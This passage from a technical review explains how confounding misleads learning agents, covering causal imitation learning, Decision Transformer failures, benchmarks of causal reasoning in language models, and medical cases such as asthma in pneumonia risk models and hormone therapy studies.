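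The researchers gave the corrected imitators the right diagram, which a learner often lacks. The method also assumes that each hidden influence lasts only a few time steps.

### Using the past to remove noise

An airline's records might show that ticket sales and prices both rise during the holidays. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, warns that a program could conclude from such records that higher prices increase sales. To learn the real effect of price on sales, the program could use changes in the price of fuel, which affect ticket prices but not how much people want to fly. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument, and the tobacco tax in the earlier example was also one.

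*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) applies the idea to a program that imitates the airline's pricing experts. The experts know about seasonal demand, which the records leave out. Operating costs also change the final price, but the experts don't know them when they set the profit margin. The program should try to infer what the experts knew about demand, but it shouldn't imitate the price changes caused by random changes in cost.

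Let s be the recorded situation at time t, u what only the expert sees, and ε the noise that nobody sees. The recorded action is

a = π(s, u) + ε

where π is the expert's policy. The noise also affects the situation, so a clone that predicts a from s learns some of the noise along with the policy. But suppose the noise at time t is unrelated to anything that happened at least k steps earlier. If we average over all the cases with the same early history, ε averages to zero. The early history is therefore an instrument, and the learner looks for a policy whose actions have the right average for each early history.

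In a simulated version of the airline problem, ordinary cloning did little better than choosing at random, even when it used the whole history. A method that removed only the noise did better, and the new method came closest to the expert. The new method's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and at k = 20 it did about as well as the method that ignored what the experts knew.

Shao and colleagues prove that the imitator's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

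T² × (c × e × v + 2d)

where T is the number of steps, c measures how strongly the noise can disturb the imitator's behaviour, e is the error in fitting the averages, and v is larger when the instrument is weaker. The last term, d, measures how much of the expert's private knowledge the history fails to reveal. More data can reduce e, but it can't reduce d.

The method also requires that the noise be added to the action and that the designer know k or an upper limit for it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that data can't generally confirm k and that the first assumption often fails in healthcare. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) allows a hidden cause to affect any number of consecutive actions and adds a first stage that looks for valid instruments.

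### Assuming the worst about the missing cases

An offline learner can also use another agent's records to estimate which actions earn the most reward, rather than copy that agent's behaviour. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Atari games in which they hid part of the screen from the learner but not from the demonstrator. In Pong, the demonstrator tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner that can't see the opponent overrates centre shots because it can't tell that their success depended on the opponent's position.

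Their learner assumes the worst about anything the records leave open. For a single decision, it values an action x in situation s at

P(x | s) × (average result of x in the records) + P(not x | s) × (worst possible result)

The second part covers the cases where the demonstrator chose something else, so nobody saw what x would have done. The true value of x can't be lower than this total. For longer games, the learner also assumes that the cases where x wasn't chosen lead to the worst next situation.

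Li and colleagues trained each program for a million steps on 12 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the cautious learner averaged 1.04 and an ordinary learner trained on the same records averaged 0.10. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, they scored 21.0 and −20.8. The researchers chose what to hide based on what the demonstrator paid attention to, and at least in Pong a player can win without it. The results might be worse if the hidden part were essential.

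Caution also gives the wrong answer in the smoking lesion. With the earlier population's figures and a worst possible result of −100, the cautious values are

smoke: 0.32 × (−37.5) + 0.68 × (−100) = −80
abstain: 0.68 × (−10) + 0.32 × (−100) = −38.8

The agent abstains. The true values are −12 and −22, so both guarantees hold, but smoking would have been better by 10.

Li and colleagues conclude that "scaling on confounded data does not scale performance". Theory supports this conclusion, because a larger model still has only the same records to learn from. A program that instead learned from its own practice on the partly hidden screen, without a demonstrator, averaged only 0.13 after a million steps but typically began to improve after about three million.

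### Asking for a high score

The Decision Transformer (2021) learns from records that include the total reward the player went on to earn. When a user specifies a high total reward, it predicts the action that would go with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as close to behavioural cloning with the desired total reward as an extra input. The method conditions on a good outcome, whereas EDT conditions on the action.

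Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this confuses luck with skill. In their example, the records come from a player who chose among three options at random. The safe option always pays 1. A small gamble pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. A larger gamble never pays exactly 1. If someone asks for a score of 1, the model computes

P(small gamble | score 1) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

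It therefore gambles a third of the time and takes the safe option otherwise, which earns an average of

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 ≈ −0.17

This example has no confounder, because the player chose at random. The records therefore show the true effect of each option, and an EDT agent would use them to take the safe one. The model fails because it uses only the games that ended with the desired score, which leaves out those where the player gambled and lost. A larger model or more records would only bring its probability of gambling closer to one third.

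Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of model can reliably reach a goal only if one can't infer anything about the player's luck from the fact that the player reached it. Their alternative, ESPER, groups the recorded games by the player's behaviour but not by luck, and labels each game with its group's average score. Asking the model for a high score then produces behaviour that scores well on average.

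In the gambling problem, the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 and ESPER scored the maximum of 1. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the Decision Transformer won 57% of games, a method that estimates the value of each action won 70%, and ESPER won 81%. Increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million frames made no difference to the Decision Transformer but brought ESPER's results closer to the scores people asked for. In Connect Four, the paper gives the Decision Transformer's score as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another, both below ESPER's 0.99.

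The problem had not shown up in earlier tests because they mostly used games and simulated robots in which luck plays little part. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the conditions under which asking for a high score is known to find the best policy. Actions must have nearly certain results, the records must include expert play, and each score must correspond to a single best action. Some of the later methods in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) involve asking for an action that did better than expected instead of one that led to a high score.

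*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) is more favourable to the basic idea. It argues that the failures arise when the definition of success doesn't match what the designer wants. When it does match, imitating successes improves on the original policy, though cautiously. To illustrate, we can remove the larger gamble from the example, so that every game ends in either 1 or −6. A player who picks each option half the time averages −0.75. Imitating that player's successes reduces gambling to a third and raises the average to −0.17. If the new policy then plays and we imitate its successes, gambling falls to a fifth and the average rises to 0.3. Repeating this leads to the safe option, but by then the agent is learning from its own trials.

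## Tests of whether trained models acquire causal knowledge

Tagor and colleagues gave their robots the right causal diagram, but a learner might be able to work out causes and effects for itself. Researchers have tested this by training neural networks in many small worlds, each with its own causal diagram, and then putting them in new worlds.

### Learning from many small worlds

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with a memory by rewarding it for good choices, without building in any notion of cause. In each episode the network faces a new causal diagram with five variables. Each variable is the sum of its direct causes, some of them counted negatively, plus a little noise. One variable is hidden and may be a confounder. The network has four steps to gather information. Then the environment sets one visible variable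 to −5 and tells the network which one. The network picks a visible variable and receives that variable's value as its reward.

Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and merely avoiding the variable set to −5 earns 0. To earn more, the network has to predict how the intervention affects the other variables. Suppose A raises B and lowers C, and the environment sets B to −5. If B had reached −5 on its own, the best guess would be that A was −2.5 and C was 2.5. But because the environment set B, A and C stay near 0. A network that relied on correlations would expect 2.5 from C and get about 0. The smoking lesion problem has the same structure, with A as the lesion, B as smoking and C as good health.

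The researchers trained separate networks on different kinds of information, then stopped training and tested the networks on 408 new diagrams. For comparison, they calculated the rewards that a player would earn if it knew every correlation in a diagram exactly but nothing about its causes.

| Condition | What the network can do in the four steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Look at cases where a variable of its choice happens to be 5 | Beats the player who knows only correlations |
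| Interventional | Set a variable of its choice to 5 and see the others | Close to the highest possible reward |
| Counterfactual | The same, but the final question is what would have happened in the last step under a different intervention | Beats the interventional network where several variables tie on average and only the noise separates them |

*Meta-reinforcement learning of causal strategies* (Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper from the same group, reports that the observational network beat the correlation player only when the variable set to −5 had a cause and no hidden confounder was involved. The interventional network did well with or without a hidden confounder. In each condition, networks that chose what to examine did better than those that examined variables at random.

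The interventional result may require less causal understanding than it seems to. With four steps and four visible variables, a network can set each variable to 5 once and store the results. Setting the same variable to −5 reverses the signs of those results, so the network can get the answer from memory without working out the causal diagram. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest this is one reason their networks learned more easily from interventions.

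The observational network also had more than correlations to learn from. It received only passive data within an episode, but over millions of training steps its rewards depended on the effects of interventions, and from that feedback it learned to infer those effects from observations. Since nothing hidden influenced the networks' choices, the experiment tested whether they had learned what interventions do, not whether they would wrongly treat their own actions as evidence.

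### Learning to experiment from recordings

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent without rewards, only by having it imitate recordings of an expert program. In each recording, the expert is given a new causal diagram with five variables, A to E, and intervenes on each variable in turn. It then receives a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and uses the results to choose the best intervention.

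In the training recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although confounders could make the two correlate. In the hardest test, D was the best variable to change to raise E. The agent could make five interventions and see the results before it received the goal. It earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices also matched the expert's more closely than those of simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or changing the variable that correlated most strongly with E. In a follow-up test, agents that could only watch the new system did not perform as well.

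The imitators in the two-door problem failed because the expert knew where the tiger was and never listened. Here the expert starts out knowing as little about the diagram as the imitator does, and learns everything from recorded experiments that the imitator can repeat. Lampinen and colleagues point out that passive data can come from experiments as well as from observation. For example, someone who only reads about a drug trial is still learning from an experiment.

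The agent could also adapt its experiments. In a version with ten variables, a signal marked the five that mattered, and the expert experimented only on those. The agent did the same for combinations of five it had never seen.

In another test, several rules fitted the training data perfectly. Agents had to pick up one of several objects, and in training the rewarded object always differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards couldn't show which feature mattered. The agents also learned to predict short explanations, which mentioned only shape for some agents and only texture for others. When the researchers then gave the unique colour, shape and texture to different objects, the agents nearly always chose by the feature in their explanations. They got past the confounding because the explanations named the feature to use, and agents given misleading explanations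 would have followed those instead.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on written versions of a game in which a player changes objects one at a time to find out which feature earns a reward. The prompt contained four example games, in which the answer was always one of two features. Chinchilla could then solve games in which the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers argue that much internet text describes interventions and their results, from scientific articles to accounts of fixing a program. They still expect agents that also learn from their own actions to be more robust.

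### What good decisions under changing conditions imply

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned if it decides well under many distribution shifts. Each shift is either an intervention on the agent's environment, such as fixing a variable at some value, or a mixture of interventions that makes one change with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

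"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that someone who knows an agent's best policy under every distribution shift it considers can reconstruct the causal diagram of everything that influences the agent's utility, along with all the probabilities. If the agent has a small regret, the reconstruction is approximate. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

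The proof looks for the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Imagine a simulated population in which an experimenter can impose anything, and a forecaster who has to say whether a random person will get cancer. With probability q the experimenter gives the person cancer directly, and otherwise makes her smoke. The chance of cancer is then

q + (1 − q) × P(cancer | do(smoke))

A good forecaster says "cancer" once the probability of cancer passes one half. If the lesion hypothesis from the earlier example is true, smoking leaves the risk at 22%, and the forecast should switch at q = 36%. If smoking itself causes the cancer, the risk is 47.5%, and the switch should come at about 5%. We can therefore work out P(cancer | do(smoke)) from the value of q at which a perfect forecaster switches, and use other mixtures to work out the rest of the diagram.

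A forecaster trained only on ordinary medical records can't learn where to switch, because the two hypotheses fit those records equally well. Richens and Everitt conclude more generally that an agent rewarded in many environments has an incentive to learn a causal model, but still can't learn one that its training data don't determine.

The theorem makes several demanding assumptions:

- The agent does well under shifts in every variable of its environment, including variables it can't observe.
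- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that matters to its utility.

It also allows rare exceptions in which the probabilities cancel out. The last assumption, that decisions don't affect the environment, fits the forecaster but excludes the smoker, whose decision may give her cancer. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop this assumption, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, according to its title, shows the same result for decisions that do affect the environment.

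### What success at many goals implies

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents whose actions do change the world. Their agent tries to achieve a given goal made up of steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the whole state.

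Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some probability. Someone tells the agent to either pull a red lever and then have the door open at most 30 times in 100 presses, or pull a blue lever and then have it open more than 30 times. If the door opens 40% of the time, a competent agent pulls the blue lever. Raising the threshold from 30 until the agent switches to the red lever shows roughly what the probability is.

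Let P be the probability that an action leads from one state to another, n the largest number of steps in the goals, and δ the agent's maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that one can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 50% and δ is 10%, the error is at most 24 percentage points for goals of 11 steps and 7.5 for goals of 101 steps. Even an agent that often fails at long goals must have learned a lot about its environment. But an agent that optimizes only for the next step can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

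This world model is a table of what each action leads to in each state. Because the agent sees the whole state, conditioning on an action gives the same prediction as intervening on it, and the theorem doesn't cover an agent facing a problem like the lesion.

Both theorems show that good decisions imply a model. The claim that a rich model protects an agent from confusing correlation with causation needs the converse, that having the model leads to good decisions. Richens and Everitt do prove a version of this, showing that a correct causal model is enough to work out the best policy under any shift. But a broad set of hypotheses or accurate predictions of ordinary data may not give an agent a correct causal model.

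Richens and Everitt also score a policy by its expected utility under intervention, as CDT does. An EDT agent with the same model may choose differently, like the agent that still abstained after seeing the trial results.

Both theorems show that the agent's policy contains enough information for someone else to build a model, but not that the agent consults a model when it acts.

### Language models and stated correlations

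A language model can answer that smoking causes cancer because that claim appears in its training text, so the answer doesn't show whether the model could have inferred it from data. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that most tests of causal understanding draw on news, Wikipedia, stories and common-sense questions, so a high score may reflect memorization. Models don't recall statistics very reliably, though. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' estimates of real-world correlations with large population surveys and found the estimates consistently and substantially wrong.

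Corr2Cause, a test from 2024, uses abstract variables so that models can't rely on remembered facts. Each problem lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then gives a causal claim. The model has to decide whether the claim holds in every causal diagram that fits the description. For example, suppose A and B both correlate with C but are independent of each other. If C caused either of them, or if all three formed a chain, A and B would correlate too, so A and B must both cause C. If we know only that A and B correlate, the claim that A causes B fails, because B might cause A.

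According to *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), none of the first 17 models tested did well. Further training on similar questions raised scores but taught the models little about causes. After such training, one model scored 95, but its score dropped to 55 when the researchers reworded the questions. Another model's score dropped from 86 to 47 when they renamed the variables.

Models that reason at length before answering produced different results. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested two of them without any special training. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are lower when a model accepts false claims or misses true ones.

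| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65 |
| o3-mini | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1, in four stages | 80 |
| o3-mini, in four stages | 84 |

In the four-stage version, the model first works out which variables are directly linked. It then finds variables that are common effects of two others, works out which other causal directions follow from these, and checks the claim. The researchers supplied this standard algorithm for finding causes in the prompts, so the scores measure how well a model carries out a known procedure. Much stronger models have appeared since these tests.

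Corr2Cause also assumes the description lists every relevant variable. If an unlisted confounder, such as the lesion, were possible, the conclusion that A causes C would no longer follow. A model that applied the same assumption to the medical records could score 100 on the test and still be wrong about the records.

*CausalFlip* (2026) guards against a different shortcut. It pairs questions with similar wording but opposite answers, and puts one of each pair in the training data and the other in the test. A model that answers by matching the wording gets the test question wrong.

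### Choosing and interpreting experiments

The most demanding of these tests gives models a broken system and lets them experiment on it. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) simulate systems such as greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards whose output has dropped. An agent has about 25 controls and 26 measurements, and it may run 15 experiments. In each experiment, it either records 400 units as they are or sets some controls and observes 400 new units. It then recommends a repair and explains what went wrong.

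The names and settings are realistic, but the simulator assigns each control's causal role at random, so knowing how real greenhouses work is a poor guide. The hidden problems include confounders, records that omit some cases, and a control that improves the reported figure without improving the real outcome. An agent passes if its repair achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its explanation is at least 80% right.

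GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with publicly available weights stayed below 4%. The table shows how often the repair alone worked for some of the hidden problems.

| Hidden problem | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded measurement looks like the cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
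| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for the two GPT-6 models come from only six systems per problem, with three attempts at each. They suggest that the best models often overcome a misleading correlation but rarely repair a system that needs two separate fixes.

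Models did much better when someone had already posed the causal question. In a second set of tasks, the agent could again collect data, but it was told which effect or probability to find. Nine of the 17 models answered at least 96% of these questions correctly in at least one set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on these tasks but almost never repaired a system. Chen and colleagues also tested models without data on harder questions, which asked for all of a variable's causes or for a decision. The models scored between 38% and 58%, so guesswork and general knowledge could account for a good part of any score. With data, the best result was 94%.

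The repair records show where agents went wrong. In the first run, Claude Opus 5.5 tested a control that really mattered, on its own, in 59% of systems, but moved one in the helpful direction in only 44%. The GPT-6 models did both in nearly 90% of systems or more, but only about half of their attempts included a working repair. In the rest, they had usually missed a second control or the right dose.

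Some of the failures came more from poor note-keeping than from poor causal reasoning. The agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra its full history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%.

Once an agent had tried a repair that worked, it recommended that repair 95% of the time. But the agents correctly explained only 55% of the working repairs. In the other cases, they had learned what to do from their own trials without understanding why it worked, which is consistent with Schulte and Poupart's argument.

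A much simpler program did almost as well as the best model, GPT-6 Astra. It ranked the controls by how strongly they correlated with the output and then tested them in experiments. Its repairs worked in about 51% of systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. Correlations were a good guide to which experiments to run, but a repair chosen from them without testing usually fails.

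## How decisions based on correlations fail in medicine

The agents in the repair tests could try a control before recommending it. Doctors can rarely experiment on the patient in front of them, so they often rely on records of how earlier patients did under treatments that other doctors chose. Medicine is a good field for measuring the errors that confounding causes, because researchers have sometimes run a randomised trial on a question they had already answered from such records.

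### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. One program learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

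Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that these patients really did die less often than average. Doctors on the project also thought people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble early and get help sooner, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk at the science association AAAS.

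If a hospital had acted on the rule, more asthma patients could have died. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die if they get intensive care and 25% die if they stay at home. As long as they all get intensive care, the records show a death rate of 5%, compared with about 11% for all patients in the data. A hospital that sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 8% would send home the asthma patients, and their death rate would rise from 5% to 25%.

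The programs estimated P(death | asthma), but the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(send home)). An EDT agent wouldn't use the first figure either, because it leaves out the action.

The project's most accurate programs were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct that by changing one number. They could have retrained the networks without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received especially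 aggressive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home too.

Caruana and colleagues later used the records of 14,199 patients from the project to train a model with parts that people can inspect and edit. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on the same data, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. Inspecting a model helps only if someone knows enough medicine to find a pattern suspicious, and the asthma pattern was easy to spot.

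### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Doctors acted on a correlation between hormone therapy and less heart disease, whereas nobody acted on the asthma rule. The Nurses' Health Study followed tens of thousands of American nurses and recorded which of them took hormones after menopause. The Women's Health Initiative later assigned women at random to take hormones or a placebo. The table compares the two studies' results.

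| Study | Treatment | Rate of coronary heart disease among women taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' Health Study, 1991 | Oestrogen | 44% lower |
| Nurses' Health Study, 1996 | Oestrogen and progestin | 61% lower |
| Women's Health Initiative, 2002 | Oestrogen and progestin | 29% higher |
| Women's Health Initiative, 2004 | Oestrogen alone | 9% lower, consistent with no effect |

The 2002 trial had 16,608 participants, and the researchers stopped it early, after about five years. Each year, there were 37 cases of heart disease per 10,000 women taking hormones and 30 per 10,000 taking the placebo. The trial therefore found harm where the correlation had suggested a benefit, though the added risk of heart disease for any one woman was small.

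Confounding explains part of the conflict. Women who took hormones tended to be wealthier and healthier than women who didn't. In *Postmenopausal Hormone Replacement Therapy and the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, Humphrey, Chan and Sox (2002) pooled the observational studies and found that the apparent protection largely disappeared in those that adjusted for social and economic position.

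The observational studies could also miss women who had a heart attack soon after starting hormones, because many of the users in those studies had already been taking them for years. In the trial of the combined treatment, the extra risk was greatest in the first year.

Suppose 1,000 women start taking hormones and 1,000 don't. In the first year, 20 users and 10 non-users have a heart attack. In the second year, 8 of the remaining 980 users and 10 of the remaining 990 non-users have one. A study that starts in the second year and enrols only women who haven't had a heart attack finds a rate about 19% lower among users, although over both years 28 users and only 20 non-users had heart attacks. This error can occur even if the two groups were alike at the start.

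The effect may also depend on a woman's age. Most women in the trials were well past menopause, whereas women usually start hormones near menopause. When the Women's Health Initiative pooled its two trials in 2007, the rate of heart disease was 24% lower with hormones among women less than 10 years past menopause and 28% higher among those at least 20 years past it. The 24% reduction could have been due to chance.

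Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments*, reanalyzed the nurses' records to answer the same question as the trial. They compared women starting the combined treatment with similar women who weren't, and followed both groups from that point. Starters had a 42% higher rate of heart disease in the first two years and a 4% lower rate over the whole period, though both figures were uncertain. Hernán and colleagues concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining disagreement with the trial. The nurses' records had contained much of the answer, but the earlier analyses had compared the wrong groups of women.

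### How often records and trials agree

Hormone therapy is famous because observational studies and randomized trials disagreed so much about it. *Healthcare Outcomes Assessed with Observational Study Designs Compared with Those Assessed in Randomized Trials* (Anglemyer, Horvath and Bero, 2014) combined 14 reviews that had each compared the two kinds of study, to test how typical such disagreement is. It compared their odds ratios, which are the odds of an outcome with a treatment divided by the odds without it. On average, the odds ratios from trials were 1.08 times those from observational studies, with an uncertainty range of 0.96 to 1.22. Eleven of the 14 reviews found no significant difference.

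An average near 1 can hide large errors in opposite directions. It can also make observational research look more reliable than it is if the researchers already knew the trial results. *Agreement of Treatment Effects for Mortality from Routinely Collected Data and Subsequent Randomized Trials* (Hemkens, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and Ioannidis, 2016) avoided the second problem by examining 16 observational studies of whether a treatment prevents deaths, all of which came before any trial on the same question. Five pointed in the opposite direction from the later trials. On average, the observational studies made the treatments look 31% better than the trials did, on the odds-ratio scale.

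Observational studies match randomized trials more closely when they are carefully designed. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) used insurance records to imitate 32 trials as closely as they could. The correlation between their results and the trials' was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect, and it rose to 0.93 for the 16 trials that the records allowed them to imitate most closely.

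These figures are much more encouraging than the pneumonia case, but they come from studies designed to remove confounding, usually by comparing patients of similar age, illness and other recorded characteristics. They don't measure how often a raw correlation gives the right answer. An agent that learned from the same records without knowing which patients to compare could do considerably worse.

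### A model that stays accurate while it does harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, shows that when a hospital's use of a prediction model harms patients, the harm can make the model look more accurate. A hospital that checks only for wrong predictions could therefore miss the harm.

A hypothetical medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre wants to treat fewer people. It trains a model on its records to predict who will survive for six months, and decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted chances. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose their treatment, even though radiotherapy works better on those tumours.

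Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 patients of each kind. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive for six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing | 600 | 600 |
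| Survivors, fast-growing | 400 | 200 |
| Survivors, total | 1,000 | 800 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Because the model uses only the type of tumour, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of non-survivors who had fast-growing ones. Before the change, both shares are 60%. Afterwards they are 75% and 67%, so the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better after the change because 200 more of the patients it predicted would do badly have died.

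Reversing the two columns gives a centre that has treated only slow-growing tumours. It uses the model to find the highest-risk patients and begins treating them too. This change saves 200 lives, but the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.60. A centre that judged the model by its AUC would keep it in the earlier case and withdraw it in this one.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can cause harm while its AUC stays steady or rises, if the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and the model then divides patients into two groups. In their simulations, this happened without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They also work out when a change in AUC shows whether the model did harm. This requires knowing whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, and it assumes the mix of patients stays the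 same.

Another test is whether a model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 40% of patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. The radiotherapy model fails this test after the change, because only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. The model that saved lives would fail it too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference.

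Many experts recommend updating a model when its predictions drift. If the radiotherapy centre did so, the new model would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance. That prediction is now correct, and the centre would go on refusing them treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar trap with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, and the model puts some transplant patients in that group. Like the agent that never takes the ten-dollar bill, the hospital won't find out if ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, because it no longer gives them ECMO.

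As a remedy, van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to some caregivers, chosen at random, and not to others. The difference in outcomes between the two groups' patients measures the effect of using the model. They also recommend models that predict how each patient would fare under each treatment, though training these requires either large trials or records that include every confounder.

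### A rational doctor with one wrong belief

The centre in the radiotherapy example follows a crude rule. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) examines a rational doctor who treats the prediction as just one more piece of evidence, and so might be expected to avoid the harm.

Suppose a model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If it learned from patients who had received little treatment, a strong treatment might extend this patient's life. If it learned from patients who had received the strongest treatment, further treatment may only add to the patient's suffering. The doctor therefore has to interpret the prediction based on how she believes past patients were treated.

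The simulated doctor is a Bayesian agent. It knows the correct causal diagram, which facts about patients the model uses and how many patients the model learned from, but it never sees those patients' records. When it sees a prediction, it updates its beliefs about those patients and about how well the treatment works. Then it compares the options using P(outcome | do(treatment)), as a CDT agent would.

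In the main simulation, survival in months depends on weight and dose:

survival = 12 − 0.1 × weight + dose + noise

Past patients received on average one unit of the drug for every 8 kilograms of body weight, plus 2 units. An 80-kilogram patient typically received 12 units and lived for 16 months. The model learned from 1,000 of these patients to predict survival from weight alone. The agent knows most of these figures, but it is uncertain how many months each unit adds (the truth is 1) and how many units patients received on average beyond the one per 8 kilograms. It can give 10 units or 20, and it gives 20 if it expects the larger dose to add more than five months compared with the smaller one. The right choice is 20, because the larger dose adds ten months.

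When the agent sees a prediction of 16 months for an 80-kilogram patient, it can reason that

16 = 12 − 8 + (months per unit) × (average past dose)

so the last two numbers must multiply to 12. If it correctly believes that the average dose was 12, it concludes that each unit adds one month. If it is nearly sure that the average was 30, it concludes that each unit adds 0.4 months, so the higher dose would add only four. It then gives 10 units, and the patient can expect 14 months instead of 24. Without the prediction, the agent would have relied on its original estimate of one month per unit and given 20.

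Nyberg and colleagues shifted one belief at a time away from the truth and ran 50 simulations for each setting, each with a new set of past patients and a new patient to treat. They compared the new patient's expected outcome with and without the model.

| Wrong belief | Effect of seeing the prediction |
|---|---|
| How well the treatment works | The agent largely corrects its mistake, and outcomes often improve |
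| How much treatment past patients received | The agent misjudges the treatment, and for some wrong beliefs outcomes are worse than without the model |
| How long patients survive for reasons other than weight and treatment | The agent misjudges the treatment, but only extreme errors change its choice |
| How much past patients weighed | No harm from a well-specified model, but possible harm from one of the wrong form |

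The model with the wrong form had no constant term, so its predictions had to start from zero. Adding more confounders, up to 32, made almost no difference to what the agent learned.

In the main simulation, a mistake about past doses has to be large to do harm. By the equation above, the agent would have to believe that the average past dose for an 80-kilogram patient was higher than about 24, twice the true figure, before it expected a gain of less than five months from the higher dose. The margin is smaller if the agent requires a larger gain. If it gave the higher dose only for a gain of at least nine months, believing that the average was 13.5 instead of 12 would be enough to make it withhold that dose.

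A second prediction could also prevent this agent's failure. Heavier patients received larger doses, so the difference between the predictions for a heavy and a light patient depends on how well the treatment works. The agent knows the other figures it needs, so it could calculate the treatment's effect from that difference. The simulation allowed only one prediction, and Nyberg and colleagues leave repeated predictions for later work.

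They also give a simpler example where further predictions wouldn't help. Let x be a patient's initial health. The treatment is a dose measured from some standard level, so it can be negative. The outcome is x plus the dose times its effect, plus noise. In one world, the average past dose and the effect are both 1, and in the other, both are −1. The average dose times the effect is 1 in both worlds, so a perfectly calibrated model predicts x + 1 for every patient in either world.

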